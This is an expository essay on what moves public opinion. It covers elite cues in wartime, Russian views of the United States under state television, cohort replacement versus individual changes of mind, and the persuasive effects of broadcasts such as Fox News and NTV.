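One simple theory is that people weigh a war's losses against what it might achieve. Mueller's work on Korea and Vietnam supports it. He found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold, so a rise from 100 casualties to 1,000 reduced support as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000.

In *Assuming the Costs of War*, Berinsky (2007) uses polls from the Second World War and the Iraq War to reject this theory. He finds little evidence that citizens make such calculations. In his account, people look to the politicians they trust. If those politicians disagree about a war, the public divides along the same lines, and if they agree, the public gives them great freedom to wage it.

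Some of his evidence comes from well-informed people, who are the most likely to hear what politicians say. Before Pearl Harbor, those who supported Roosevelt and those who opposed him held increasingly different views on intervention. After the attack, when leaders of both parties backed the war, the two groups converged. Support then held up as American deaths mounted, though it should have fallen if people were judging the war by its casualties. In a survey experiment on Iraq, he told some respondents the true number of American dead, which hardly changed their view of the war.

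Gallup's published polls fit part of this account. Teaching American History's *Gallup Polls January 1940-January 1941* includes a May 1940 poll in which 68% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans preferred a candidate who would give Britain and France all help short of troops. In January 1941, 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans approved of Lend-Lease. The gap between the parties had grown from 4 points to 12 as their leaders began to fight over aid, though the questions are too different for a strict comparison.

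But most Republican voters still approved of a bill that most Republicans in Congress went on to oppose, perhaps partly because their 1940 presidential candidate, Wendell Willkie, supported it. A theory of cues has to predict which leader people will follow when leaders of the same party disagree, because after the fact one can usually find a leader who took the voters' side.

Party also mattered less than region. In September 1940, 70% of southerners thought helping England mattered more than staying out of the war, compared with 43% in the western Midwest. Southern Democrats in Congress strongly favoured aid, so southerners may have been following their leaders here too, but voters in each region may instead have elected people who already agreed with them.

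#### Cases that count against leaders

The Swedish and Finnish publics favoured joining NATO before their governments did, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which opinion follows leaders. Sweden's prime minister, Magdalena Andersson, warned in early March 2022 that applying would make the region less stable, and her party endorsed membership only in mid-May, when polls already showed more Swedes for it than against. Finland's president and prime minister waited until 12 May to call for membership, by which time Yle's polls had shown majority support for ten weeks. But other politicians had long favoured joining, and no leader in either country played down Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so opinion did not shift without any cues from politicians.

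Churchill was less successful at persuading Americans in 1946, even though events were moving them toward his view. In his speech at Fulton, Missouri, he warned of an "iron curtain" across Europe and proposed a close partnership between Britain and the United States. Few speeches have had more attention, and 68% of respondents in a Gallup poll later that month had heard of it. Americans shared his suspicion of Russia, but only 18% of the whole sample approved of his suggestion, while 40% disapproved. They may have rejected it because he was a foreigner.

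The Iraq war gives critics a different objection. Good Authority, a political-science blog, describes research by Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino on the months before the 2003 invasion. Leading Democrats said very little against the war, yet many Democratic voters opposed it. Hayes and Guardino suggest that these voters took their cue from foreign leaders, whose opposition American news had widely reported. Berinsky replies that Democrats could also have opposed the war because Bush, a president they disliked, wanted it. Both explanations are plausible, but if silence, foreign leaders and disliked leaders can all serve as cues, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the theory.

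Opinion on SALT II, an arms-control treaty with the Soviet Union, shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of events from the effect of politicians' reactions to them. Smith reports that a plurality of informed Americans supported the treaty when the two governments signed it in June 1979, and that a plurality opposed it by early autumn. In between, the press reported strong opposition in the Senate and the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and senators determined how alarming that discovery seemed.

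In a passage quoted in MIT Political Science's *Research from Prof. Adam Berinsky's 2009 book In the Time of War*, Berinsky accepts that Pearl Harbor and 11 September affected support for war, but holds that this support mostly followed political conflict at home. That seems about right for the United States. A direct attack or an invasion of a neighbouring country needs little explanation, and almost everyone's opinion shifts. People rely on those they trust to interpret a brigade in Cuba or a weapons programme in Iraq, so opinion is likely to split unless those trusted people agree.

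### Russian opinion and state television

Russia is a case where leaders agree because one of them controls what the others can say on television. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, has asked people since 1990 how they feel about the United States. Russia Matters' *Predictable Continuity* (2026) translates the question as "How do you generally feel now about the United States of America?" Levada's recent samples have about 1,600 people, and a change of less than five points between two polls may be noise.

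| Period | What happened | Good opinion of the US (%) | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 1998–May 1999 | NATO bombed Yugoslavia | 67 → 32 | 67 by Feb 2000 |
| July–Sept 2008 | Russia fought Georgia | 43 → 23 | 53 by Sept 2009 |
| Jan–May 2014 | Russia annexed Crimea | 43 → 18 | 12 in Jan 2015 |
| May–July 2018 | Trump and Putin met in Helsinki | 20 → 42 | 33 by Sept 2018 |
| Nov 2021–March 2022 | Russia invaded Ukraine | 45 → 17 | 16 in Sept 2024 |
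| Sept 2024–Aug 2025 | Trump returned to office | 16 → 48 | 34 in Oct 2025 |

These readings, from the Levada Center, are among the fastest repeated swings in any country's polls. The share of Russians with a good opinion of the United States fell by 25 points in four months in 2014 and rose by 22 points in two months in 2018. But it fell just as quickly in 1999, two years before a state-controlled company took over NTV, the main independent network. Many Russians sympathized with Serbia, so its bombing could turn them against the United States without any direction from the Kremlin.

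American opinion has changed just as fast with a free press. Gallup found that favourable views of Russia fell from 63% early in 2003 to 41% that March, after Russia opposed an invasion of Iraq, then returned to about 60% within a few years. So the speed at which Russian opinion changes is not in itself evidence of state television's influence.

The upward swings are more informative. The Helsinki summit settled little, but Russian politicians and state television presented it as a success, and 83% of Russians had followed or heard about it, according to The Moscow Times (2018). Russian opinion of the United States had also improved after Trump's election in November 2016. Carnegie Endowment (2017) reports that 60% of Russians supported him straight after the vote, although people in focus groups remembered that Obama had promised better relations too. The share with a good opinion of the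 United States rose from 28% that November to 37% in January, then fell to 24% by May.

Russians' views of the United States improved even more in 2025. The share naming it among the countries most hostile to Russia fell from 76% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Most Russians Do Not View U.S. as Top Enemy* (2025). Germany replaced it at the top of the list, with 55%. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, much of the change was due to state television, which more than half of Russians rely on for news. On the Kremlin's orders, state television publicised Trump's hints that he might accept some Russian demands over Ukraine.

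Between September 2024 and May 2025, Russians' good opinion of the United States rose by 21 points, while their good opinion of the European Union rose by only 5 and of Ukraine not at all. They had changed their minds mainly about the United States, rather than simply tiring of hostility or warming to the West in general. It was the one opponent that television had begun to praise, but also the one whose policy had really changed, so Russians might have reached the same view with an uncensored press.

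Comparing how much each news audience in Russia warmed to the United States during 2025 would help show whether television drove the change. If it did, television viewers should have warmed the most. Levada Center's *Attitudes towards China, the United States, the EU, and Ukraine* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 51% of Russians who got their news from YouTube channels had a good opinion of the United States, while 50% of those who relied on television had a bad one. The difference is weak evidence of either medium's effect, because the television audience is older and older Russians have long been more hostile to the United States.

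State control of television also couldn't sustain the improvement in Russians' opinion of the United States. The share with a good opinion fell from 48% in August 2025 to 34% in October. Russia Matters' *Is EU Overtaking US as Russia's Main Adversary in Eyes of Russians?* suggests that hopes for the Trump–Putin summit in August had helped to raise it. The state may be able to use television to tell people that peace is close, but people notice when a war continues, as this one did after the summit.

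### Fear in the answers

All of this assumes that Russians tell pollsters what they think. Levada interviews people at home, and the Russian state has registered it as a "foreign agent", a label for organisations that the state accuses of acting under foreign influence. Since March 2022 Russians have risked prosecution for criticising the army. Some people may give the official view to be safe, while others refuse to be interviewed.

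Researchers use list experiments to estimate the first problem. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see a list of three harmless items and say how many they agree with. The other half see the same list with a sensitive item added, such as support for Putin. Respondents don't say which items they agree with, so they don't reveal their opinion on the sensitive one. If the average count is 1.5 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, about 80% must agree with the sensitive item.

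*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in early 2015 and estimated support for Putin at about 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. *Solid Support or Secret Dissent?* (Chapkovskiy and Schaub, 2022) used an online survey to measure support for the invasion of Ukraine, and found 71% support when people were asked directly and 61% in the list experiment. Both results suggest that some people hid their lack of support, but not enough to turn a majority into a minority.

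With 800 people in each half of the sample and a typical spread of answers, a list experiment has a margin of error of about 9 points, nearly three times that of a direct question. People also tend to undercount when a list gets longer, even if the extra item is harmless. Frye and his colleagues repeated their work between 2020 and 2022 and at first seemed to find Putin 10 to 20 points less popular than direct polls implied. But tests with harmless items showed that the method itself can produce a shortfall, so they could not tell how much of the gap was due to concealment. List experiments also miss people who refuse to be interviewed.

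Fear distorts the measured speed of change only if it changed between two polls, since a constant amount of concealment would cancel out. Suppose that fear hid ten points of goodwill towards the United States in September 2024, about the size of the concealment that Chapkovskiy and Schaub found on the war, and that by August 2025, with television praising Trump, nobody was hiding it any more. The true rise would then have been 22 points in 11 months instead of 32. That would still be more than twice the largest twelve-month gain in support for same-sex marriage in the United States.

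## Generational replacement and individual changes of mind

A country's opinion can change even if nobody in it changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views become adults. This replacement moves national opinion by only about half a percentage point a year, even when the generations disagree sharply. Wartime shifts in opinion took months, so nearly all of that change must have come from adults changing their minds. For trends that last decades, such as the rise in support for same-sex marriage, researchers have to work out how much came from replacement and how much from individual changes of mind.

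### Splitting a trend in two

A cohort is a group of people born in the same year or range of years, and cohort replacement is the turnover of generations. Researchers often separate cohort replacement from individual changes of mind using a linear decomposition that the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applies this method to American surveys from 1973 to 2018.

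The method starts by fitting one equation to all the surveys at once:

support = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year)

Here b is the yearly change among people with the same birth year, and c is the difference, within any one survey, between people born a year apart. The two parts of the trend are then:

- change within cohorts = b × the number of years between the first and last surveys
- cohort replacement = c × the rise in the average adult's birth year between those surveys

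Suppose two surveys are 20 years apart, support rises by 0.5 points a year within each cohort (b), and support is 0.4 points higher for each later year of birth (c). The average adult was born in 1945 in the first survey and in 1961 in the last, a rise of only 16 years because the population has aged. Change within cohorts adds 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, and replacement adds 0.4 × 16 = 6.4. Support therefore rises by 16.4 points, and replacement accounts for 39% of the rise. If the two parts don't add up to roughly the change in the polls, a linear model fits the data badly.

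Generational replacement and individual changes of mind can also cancel out. If b were −0.32, living adults would have moved 6.4 points against the proposal and total support wouldn't have changed. Kranjac and Wagmiller suspected that something like this happened before 1991, when acceptance of same-sex relationships hardly changed even though younger cohorts were more tolerant.

The decomposition doesn't explain why people within a cohort changed. They may have responded to events that reached everyone, or changed because they grew older. Surveys alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, so none of the three can vary while the other two stay fixed.

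Gelman (2008), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, gives an example with three trends in American party loyalty. The whole country becomes one point more Democratic each year, each person becomes one point more Republican with each year of age, and each birth year is one point more Republican than the one before. These trends cancel out, so no poll could detect them.

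The 20-year example has the same problem. Its figures fit equally well if ageing has no effect on support, or if ageing lowers support by 0.2 points a year, events raise it by 0.7, and each birth year is only 0.2 points more favourable than the last. Researchers have to choose between these explanations using an assumption from outside the data, and Gelman argues that some assumptions are more sensible than others. The ambiguity matters less for measuring how far living adults moved, since b includes the effects of both ageing and events.

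### The speed limit of replacement

Generational replacement moves opinion faster when more adults are replaced each year and when the newcomers' views differ more from those of the people who die. If 1.5% of adults are replaced each year, and support is 40 points higher among the newcomers, opinion moves by 0.015 × 40 = 0.6 points a year. At that rate, a ten-point change takes about 17 years.

The 1.5% figure is about right for the United States. People who reach adulthood can expect to live a little over 60 more years, so in a population of constant size about 1.6% of adults would be replaced each year. The actual population is growing. It has about 265 million adults, and each year about 4 million people turn 18 (1.5%) and 3 million adults die (1.1%). If the new adults are 20 points above the national average and those who die are 20 points below it, opinion moves by 0.015 × 20 + 0.011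 × 20, or about 0.5 points a year. Immigration also adds adults, but their views don't necessarily differ from the average in the same direction as those of people turning 18.

A 40-point gap is already large. It could mean 70% support among 18-year-olds and 30% among people at the end of their lives. The table shows how large the gap would have to be for replacement alone to produce some of the rates Rosenfeld measured in the GSS, assuming 1.5% turnover.

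| Trend | Points a year | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Median attitude | 0.24 | 16 |
| 90th percentile | 0.79 | 53 |
| 95th percentile | 0.97 | 65 |
| Same-sex marriage | 1.76 | 117 |

A typical attitude could therefore drift at its measured speed without any adult changing their mind. Support for same-sex marriage rose too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. Even if every new adult had supported it and everyone who died had opposed it, replacement would have raised support by only 1.5 points a year.

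No campaign can speed up generational replacement. A campaign aimed at teenagers could widen the gap between generations, but its effect on national opinion would take decades to build up. For national opinion to move faster, people who are already adults would have to change their minds.

### How much of the change was generational

The broadest comparison of the two sources of change is Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*. It covers 283 attitudes, behaviours and other characteristics that the GSS measured at least four times over at least 20 years between 1972 and 2018. For each one, Hout calculated how much knowing people's birth cohort improved predictions of their answers, and how much knowing the survey year did. The data contained far more birth years than survey years, which would have favoured cohorts, so he grouped the birth years into 32 categories to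 match the number of survey years.

Birth cohort improved the prediction more for 195 of the 283 (69%). The examples below use his measure, a correlation that runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction).

| Question | Added by survey year | Added by birth cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech and other liberties for an atheist | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Whether premarital sex is wrong | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Legal marijuana | 0.19 | 0.18 |
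| Same-sex marriage | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Confidence in Congress | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Confidence in the press | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Confidence in institutions rises and falls in all age groups at once, as one would expect of opinions that respond to scandals and elections. Views on premarital sex differ mostly by generation.

Changes within cohorts usually went in the same direction as the differences between them, so they mostly added to the liberal shift across generations. Of the 224 opinions and attitudes, 62% were more liberal in the newest cohorts than in the oldest, and 5% were more conservative. Within cohorts, 51% became more liberal over the years and 11% became more conservative.

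Hout's results don't measure how much of each past trend came from replacement. Respondents' birth years span more than a century, but the surveys span only 46 years, so part of the difference between the oldest and youngest cohorts hasn't yet affected the national total. For same-sex marriage, for example, cohort and survey year improved the prediction equally, but replacement produced much less than half of the rise in support.

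That estimate comes from Baunach (2011), in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*, and a follow-up the next year. Flores (2013), in *Contextualizing Change in Public Opinion*, reports that she attributed about one-third of the change to cohort replacement. That share is consistent with the speed limit, since support in the GSS rose by about 1.4 points a year between 1988 and 2008, and a third of that is just under half a point. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which extends the data to 2018, also attributes the rise mainly to change among people of all ages. Flores also cites a study of California that attributed about half of the change there to replacement, so the share may vary from place to place.

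It is harder to establish why individuals changed their minds. Baunach found that most of the change didn't come from the factors in her model, such as religion or party, and concluded that there had been a cultural shift. Flores objects that this leaves the change unexplained. He found that opinion changed at different speeds in different states, which a uniform national shift would not produce. He suggests that ballot campaigns on marriage made people think about an issue they would otherwise have ignored.

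### Do changes of mind last?

Change within a cohort might still not mean that individuals had changed their minds for good, since some people's answers vary from one interview to the next anyway. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used three rounds of interviews to tell lasting changes from temporary ones. They compared two models:

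- Active updating: each answer equals the person's previous answer plus any new influences. A change lasts until something else changes it, so the best guess at the third answer is the second.
- Settled dispositions: each answer equals a fixed personal baseline plus temporary influences. People drift back, so the best guess at the third answer is the average of the first two.

If a person answers "no" and then "yes", the third answer should be "yes" under active updating. Under settled dispositions, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, because either of the first two answers may have been the departure from the person's baseline.

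In *Nobody (really) changes*, Kiley examines answers to the question of whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion for any reason. Of the 2,297 people who answered it three times, 424 gave different answers in the first two interviews. If none of them had really changed their minds, about 212 would have repeated their second answer in the third interview by chance. The actual number was 227. The difference of 15 people is less than 1% of the sample and small enough to be due to chance.

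The excess underestimates how many people changed their minds, because some of them would have repeated their second answer by chance anyway. If x people changed for good and the rest of the 424 were equally likely to give either answer, then x + (424 − x)/2 = 227, so x is 30. That is still only 1.3% of the sample over two years.

To compare many questions, Kiley and Vaisey fitted an equation that contains both models:

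third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

If people have settled dispositions, the first two answers predict the third equally well and φ is 0.5. As lasting change becomes more common, φ rises towards 1. The other number, β, measures how consistently people answer.

They applied this to 183 questions from GSS panels that ran between 2006 and 2014, each with three interviews over four years. On 75 questions, or about 40%, they found no evidence of lasting change. The other 108 showed some, but φ was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. On most questions, by their count, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change in two years, and the share was no higher than 5% on any question.

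#### The exceptions

All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to intense public attention to the issue, along with support for same-sex marriage from Barack Obama, other leading Democrats and some Republicans.

Other exceptions were questions whose subject had changed. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ of all, but only the 2008–2012 panel showed clear lasting change. The president changed between that panel's first two interviews, so people were mostly judging a different president rather than changing their minds about the same one. That panel's φ was 0.95, compared with 0.57 for the panel that took place entirely under Obama.

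Lasting change was also more common when something external helped maintain it. Someone who joins a church makes friends there, and a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. Party loyalty fits this pattern too. People who switched party tended to stay with their new party, whereas those over 30 who called themselves more liberal or conservative than before usually drifted back.

Being young made less difference to whether people changed their minds than the theory of generations would suggest. Of the 108 questions with some lasting change, only 22 showed a fairly consistent difference by age. Younger people changed more on 14 of those. Older people changed more on the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because people form a view on that question only when they have to.

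### What the panel test can miss

Lasting changes of mind can shift national opinion even if few people have them. If 1% of adults permanently change their minds over two years, all in the same direction, national opinion moves by half a point a year. That is twice as fast as the median GSS attitude and about as fast as generational replacement with a 40-point gap. In practice, some people move each way, so the net effect is smaller. Even so, the panel results don't establish that replacement caused most of the change on any particular issue.

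Marijuana legalisation shows how hard it is to separate generational replacement from individual changes of mind. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs of lasting change in individuals' views and concluded that replacement had driven the recent trend. But in Gallup's polls, support rose from 31% in 2000 to 50% in 2011, or 1.7 points a year. Replacement could not have raised support that fast even if every new adult had been in favour and everyone who died had been against, so many living adults must have changed their minds.

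The test could miss them when everyone's answers shift in one direction, because the shift then appears in α, the constant, and not in φ. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this limitation. A successful mass campaign would produce this kind of shift. Errors in the answers also push φ towards 0.5, because a mistake looks the same as a temporary change of mind.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated their analysis with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They analysed each panel separately, giving 536 combinations of question and panel. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and a model of active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, all about behaviour: reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to a bar. Answers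 about marijuana legalisation showed lasting change in at least one panel.

This supports the original finding, but it isn't an independent replication, because it uses the same people and the same questions. It also can't measure how many people changed. Few issues had a turning point between 2006 and 2014, and most four-year panels will miss people who change slowly or only once in 20 years.

In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used six long-running panel studies and found strong evidence that people make lasting changes in their attitudes and values as they go through life. These changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

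The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers should have been asking how much people change, rather than whether they do. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change within individuals was common but generally small. In the United States, change was less common among college graduates than among others.

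Most adults, most of the time, return to roughly the opinion they held before. A person who gives a new answer after hearing an argument may well give the old one two years later, and researchers who interview people only twice can't tell whether a change will last.

### When one party moves first

Living adults change their minds at different times, which can make a shared trend look like a growing conflict. Baldassarri and Park's *Was There a Culture War?* compared supporters of the two main parties on 78 issues in American surveys from 1972 to 2016.

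On economic and civil-rights issues, the parties' supporters generally moved apart. About 32% of Americans thought the government should make sure everyone has a job and a good standard of living in both 1972 and 2016. But between 1972 and 2012, support rose from 39% to 47% among Democrats and fell from 20% to 13% among Republicans, widening the gap from 19 points to 34.

On most moral issues, supporters of both parties became more liberal, but Democrats started earlier. To see how this affects the gap between the parties, suppose the log odds of support among Democrats rise by 0.1 a year, which produces an S-shaped curve in support, and Republicans follow the same curve ten years later.

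| Year | 0 | 22 | 27 | 44 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats (%) | 10 | 50 | 62 | 90 | 95 |
| Republicans (%) | 4 | 27 | 38 | 77 | 87 |
| Gap (points) | 6 | 23 | 24 | 13 | 8 |

Both parties were moving toward the same position, but the gap between them quadrupled in the first 27 years, so someone who studied only that period might conclude that they were polarising.

Opinion on job discrimination against gay people followed this pattern. In the late 1980s, about half of each party's supporters favoured laws against such discrimination. Support rose among Democrats during the 1990s while it stayed level among Republicans, and a large gap opened. Republicans began to catch up in the late 1990s, and by 2012 the gap had almost closed, with four-fifths of the public in favour.

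Baldassarri and Park conclude that opinion on moral issues moved too fast for generational replacement to explain. They also think it unlikely that people switching parties produced the pattern, because party loyalty is stable. Kiley and Vaisey's results weaken the argument about parties a little. Party loyalty showed more lasting change than any other political attitude they tested, though few people switched parties.

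The two pairs of researchers disagree more seriously about the influence of political leaders. Kiley and Vaisey think leaders helped move opinion on gay rights by changing their own positions. Baldassarri and Park note that Republican voters became more liberal on moral issues while most of their leaders became more conservative, the opposite of what a theory of elite cues predicts. They suggest that new views spread through conversation instead. People mostly discuss politics with supporters of their own party and tend to share controversial opinions only with those they expect to agree, so a view that starts among Democrats takes longer to reach Republicans. But gay relatives are about as common in Republican families as in Democratic ones, which may be why Republicans caught up so quickly on gay rights. Researchers can't use the surveys to test this account because the surveys don't record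 who talked to whom.

Later adopters do not always catch up. Approval of legal abortion rose among supporters of both parties in the 1970s, but Republicans turned against it in the late 1980s and the gap kept growing. Baldassarri and Park call this arrested development and treat it as an exception. Their data end in 2016, when same-sex marriage still seemed to be in the early part of the curve, with Republican support behind but rising. Republican support has fallen since 2022, so opinion on same-sex marriage may instead follow the same path as opinion on abortion.

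## Effects of media and campaigns run by people

Repeated polls show how fast adults change their minds, but not why. Researchers have looked for causes by matching polls with television news, comparing places that could and couldn't receive a channel, and randomly choosing who gets a message. Their estimates range from no effect for most contact by election campaigns to a swing of about nine points from an independent television channel. The effects of a single message often faded within weeks, but those of a channel that stayed on the air could last for years.

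### Television news between two polls

In *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987), Page, Shapiro and Dempsey compared changes in opinion with what the news had reported between polls. They used 80 policy questions that American pollsters had asked twice, about three months apart on average. Of these, 32 were on foreign affairs and defence and 48 on domestic matters. For each day from two months before the first poll until the second, they used summaries of television news, usually from one randomly chosen network. Coders who didn't know how opinion had changed noted who was speaking or acting in each relevant story, and scored that person's position on the policy from −2 (clearly against) to +2 (clearly in favour).

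Support changed by about five points in three months on average, counting rises and falls alike. Between two polls of 1,500 people, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of one and a half to two points, so most of the movement was probably real. Short-term movements often reverse, so multiplying by four would badly overstate the annual rate. It would give 20 points a year, about 80 times the median rate in the GSS.

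The researchers then predicted support in the second poll from support in the first and the total score of each source's stories. The table shows the change in later support, in percentage points, associated with one extra story mildly in favour of the policy (a score of +1). Asterisks mark statistically significant estimates.

| Source of the story | Broadcast before the first poll | Broadcast between the polls |
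|---|---|---|
| Commentators and reporters | +2.16 | +4.34* |
| Experts | −0.16 | +3.37* |
| Opposition party | −0.51* | +0.44 |
| President | −0.47* | +0.30 |
| Events with no clear human author | −0.53 | +0.54 |
| Interest groups | −0.29 | −0.38 |
| Courts | +1.37 | −2.02* |

Page and colleagues attribute these differences to credibility, since viewers trusted commentators and experts but suspected business lobbies and protesters of promoting their own interests. The results for presidents fit this explanation. When more than half the public approved of the president, each mildly favourable story about his position was associated with a gain of 0.58 points, though the estimate falls just short of statistical significance. For unpopular presidents, the gain was 0.05 points. The researchers conclude that a popular president who keeps arguing for a policy can expect to move opinion by five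 to ten points over several months. Foreigners had no clear effect of their own, which fits Churchill's failure to persuade Americans to support his alliance in 1946.

#### Why earlier news has a negative coefficient

Most of the numbers in the middle column are negative. With all sources added together, each mildly favourable story before the first poll went with a fall of 0.30 points in support by the second. It is more likely that the effect of the earlier stories wore off than that praise for a policy turned people against it.

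Suppose support for a policy is normally 50%, and ten favourable television stories raise it to 60%. A pollster measures support then and again three months later, after the coverage has stopped. If the whole effect has faded, support is back at 50%, a fall of ten points, so the coefficient on the earlier stories is −1 point per story. If half the effect has faded, support is at 55% and the coefficient is −0.5. The coefficient would be zero only if the effect were permanent.

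Presidents' coefficients are −0.47 before the first poll and +0.30 after it, as one would expect if most of their influence disappeared within months. Commentators are the exception, because the coefficient for their earlier stories is positive, though not significant. Two polls per question are too few to estimate how fast influence fades, and some effects may also have taken time to appear.

The timing of polls contributes to this pattern, because pollsters often first ask about a proposal when it is new and getting friendly coverage. Objections come later, and by the second poll support had dropped by 2.7 points on average. Some of this drop must therefore come from hearing objections rather than from forgetting. The equation accounts for objections reported on television, but not for those people heard from friends or read in a newspaper.

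#### Why the estimates may not be causal

One mildly favourable comment by a newsreader probably didn't move 4% of the country, and Page and colleagues don't think it did. They suggest that a commentator's view may reflect something wider, such as a consensus among journalists and politicians that also reached the public by many other routes. If so, public opinion would have changed almost as much without the commentator.

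Public support for the SALT II treaty, for example, fell by 19 points between June and November 1979, while retired generals and arms experts testified against it. But the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba could have alarmed the experts and the public independently. Public opinion can also influence commentators, who want an audience and may say what they sense it already thinks.

The equation also has 20 measures of news for only 80 questions, which makes it easy to fit chance patterns. These measures seem to explain 57% of the variance in opinion change, but a standard correction for the number of measures reduces that to 41%. However, the researchers had found a similar result for editorial columns in *The New York Times*, using 56 other pairs of polls, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The similar result doesn't rule out common causes, since newspapers and television report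 the same events and quote many of the same people. Page and Shapiro later also asked who trains, funds and selects the people whom television presents as experts.

### When leaders agree and when they divide

The political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* offers an account of how agreement or disagreement among leaders would reach the public. It assumes that most people have no fixed view on most issues. In his account, they remember a mixture of things they have heard and answer pollsters based on whatever comes to mind, so opinion changes when the mixture changes.

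Two of his assumptions determine who changes, and *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout, states both. People who follow politics closely are more likely to receive a message. People resist messages that clash with their general outlook, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. The chance that a message changes someone is therefore:

chance of changing = chance of receiving it × chance of accepting it once received

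Here is an invented example for people whose outlook clashes with a president's message.

| Attention to politics | Receive it | Accept it if received | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

People who follow politics moderately closely change their opinions most, because they hear the message but don't recognise it as coming from the other side. Those who hardly follow politics would be easy to persuade, but the message seldom reaches them.

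When leaders of all parties agree, people get no signal to resist the message. Attentive people hear the most of it and mostly accept it, so their opinions move the furthest, and national opinion moves in the same direction. When leaders divide along party lines, attentive people hear both messages and accept the one from their own side. The two camps then move apart, though national opinion may hardly change. Berinsky's polls from before and after Pearl Harbor fit both patterns.

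Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, uses a 2008 survey of registered voters to test whether well-informed people adopt all of their party's positions together. In the best-informed quarter, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on families earning over $200,000 also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest of that quarter. The Iraq war divided the same people. Zaller sees no logical connection between any two of these issues, so he thinks well-informed people were taking their positions from their party. He admits that a survey taken at one time can't rule out that people with similar values reasoned their way to similar answers.

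Zaller also thinks he claimed too much in his book. Leaders have had little success in changing some opinions, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes, and often they don't try. John Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if he lost South Vietnam to communism, although polls showed no such strong feeling. A leader who chooses a position because he expects the public to like it will appear to have led opinion when he was partly following it. Zaller cites Gabriel Lenz, who found that people adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. Some of the shift in polls after a leader speaks may only reflect party loyalty.

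### Television and radio that reached some places and not others

News and leaders both respond to events, so their effect on opinion is hard to separate from the effect of the events, as with Russian state television in 2025. Some researchers have avoided this problem by studying places that received a broadcast for reasons unrelated to local opinion, such as a cable contract or the position of a transmitter.

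*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) studies Fox News, the conservative channel launched in October 1996. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) studies NTV, the only national TV channel in Russia that was independent of the government in 1999. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) studies German radio, which went from opposing the Nazis to promoting them after Hitler came to power in 1933.

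| Broadcast | Effect on the vote (points) | Time it had to work |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 1996–2000 | Republicans +0.4 to +0.7 in towns with the channel | Up to four years |
| NTV, December 1999 | Government party −8.9, main opposition parties +6.3 | About three months |
| German radio against the Nazis, September 1930 | Nazis −4.1 | About a year |
| German radio for the Nazis, March 1933 | Nazis +2.9 | Five weeks |

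These are effects on votes, and people can change their vote without changing their views on policy. Some people who would otherwise have stayed at home also vote.

#### Fox News

Local cable companies in the United States began carrying Fox News at different times. By November 2000, one large company offered the channel in about a third of the towns it served, and another in only 7.5%. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns with and without the channel, using a sample of 9,256. After controlling for location and local cable service, they found that towns that would later get Fox had not been moving towards the Republicans between 1988 and 1996, so the channel doesn't seem to have chosen places that were already shifting. An earlier draft of the paper had found no effect, which is a reason for caution.

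Since about 35% of households could get the channel, the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. This was small compared with the overall 3.5-point swing to the Republicans in these towns, but it was probably enough to decide the 2000 presidential election.

A small effect on a town can mean a large effect on the few who watch. Economists measure the latter with the persuasion rate, the share of viewers not already on the channel's side whom it wins over. Ignoring changes in turnout, the calculation is:

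persuasion rate = effect on the town's vote ÷ (share of residents who start watching × share of them not already Republican voters)

DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimates of Fox News's persuasion rate vary widely because they depend on who counts as a viewer. The rate is 3% to 8% when they count anyone who remembered watching in the past week, and 11% to 28% when they count only people whose diaries recorded at least half an hour of viewing. For example, suppose the channel raises the Republican vote share by 0.5 percentage points, 10% of residents start watching, and 60% of those new viewers would not otherwise have voted Republican. The persuasion rate is then 0.005/(0.10 × 0.60), or about 8%. If only 3% of residents start watching, the same effect implies a rate of about 28%.

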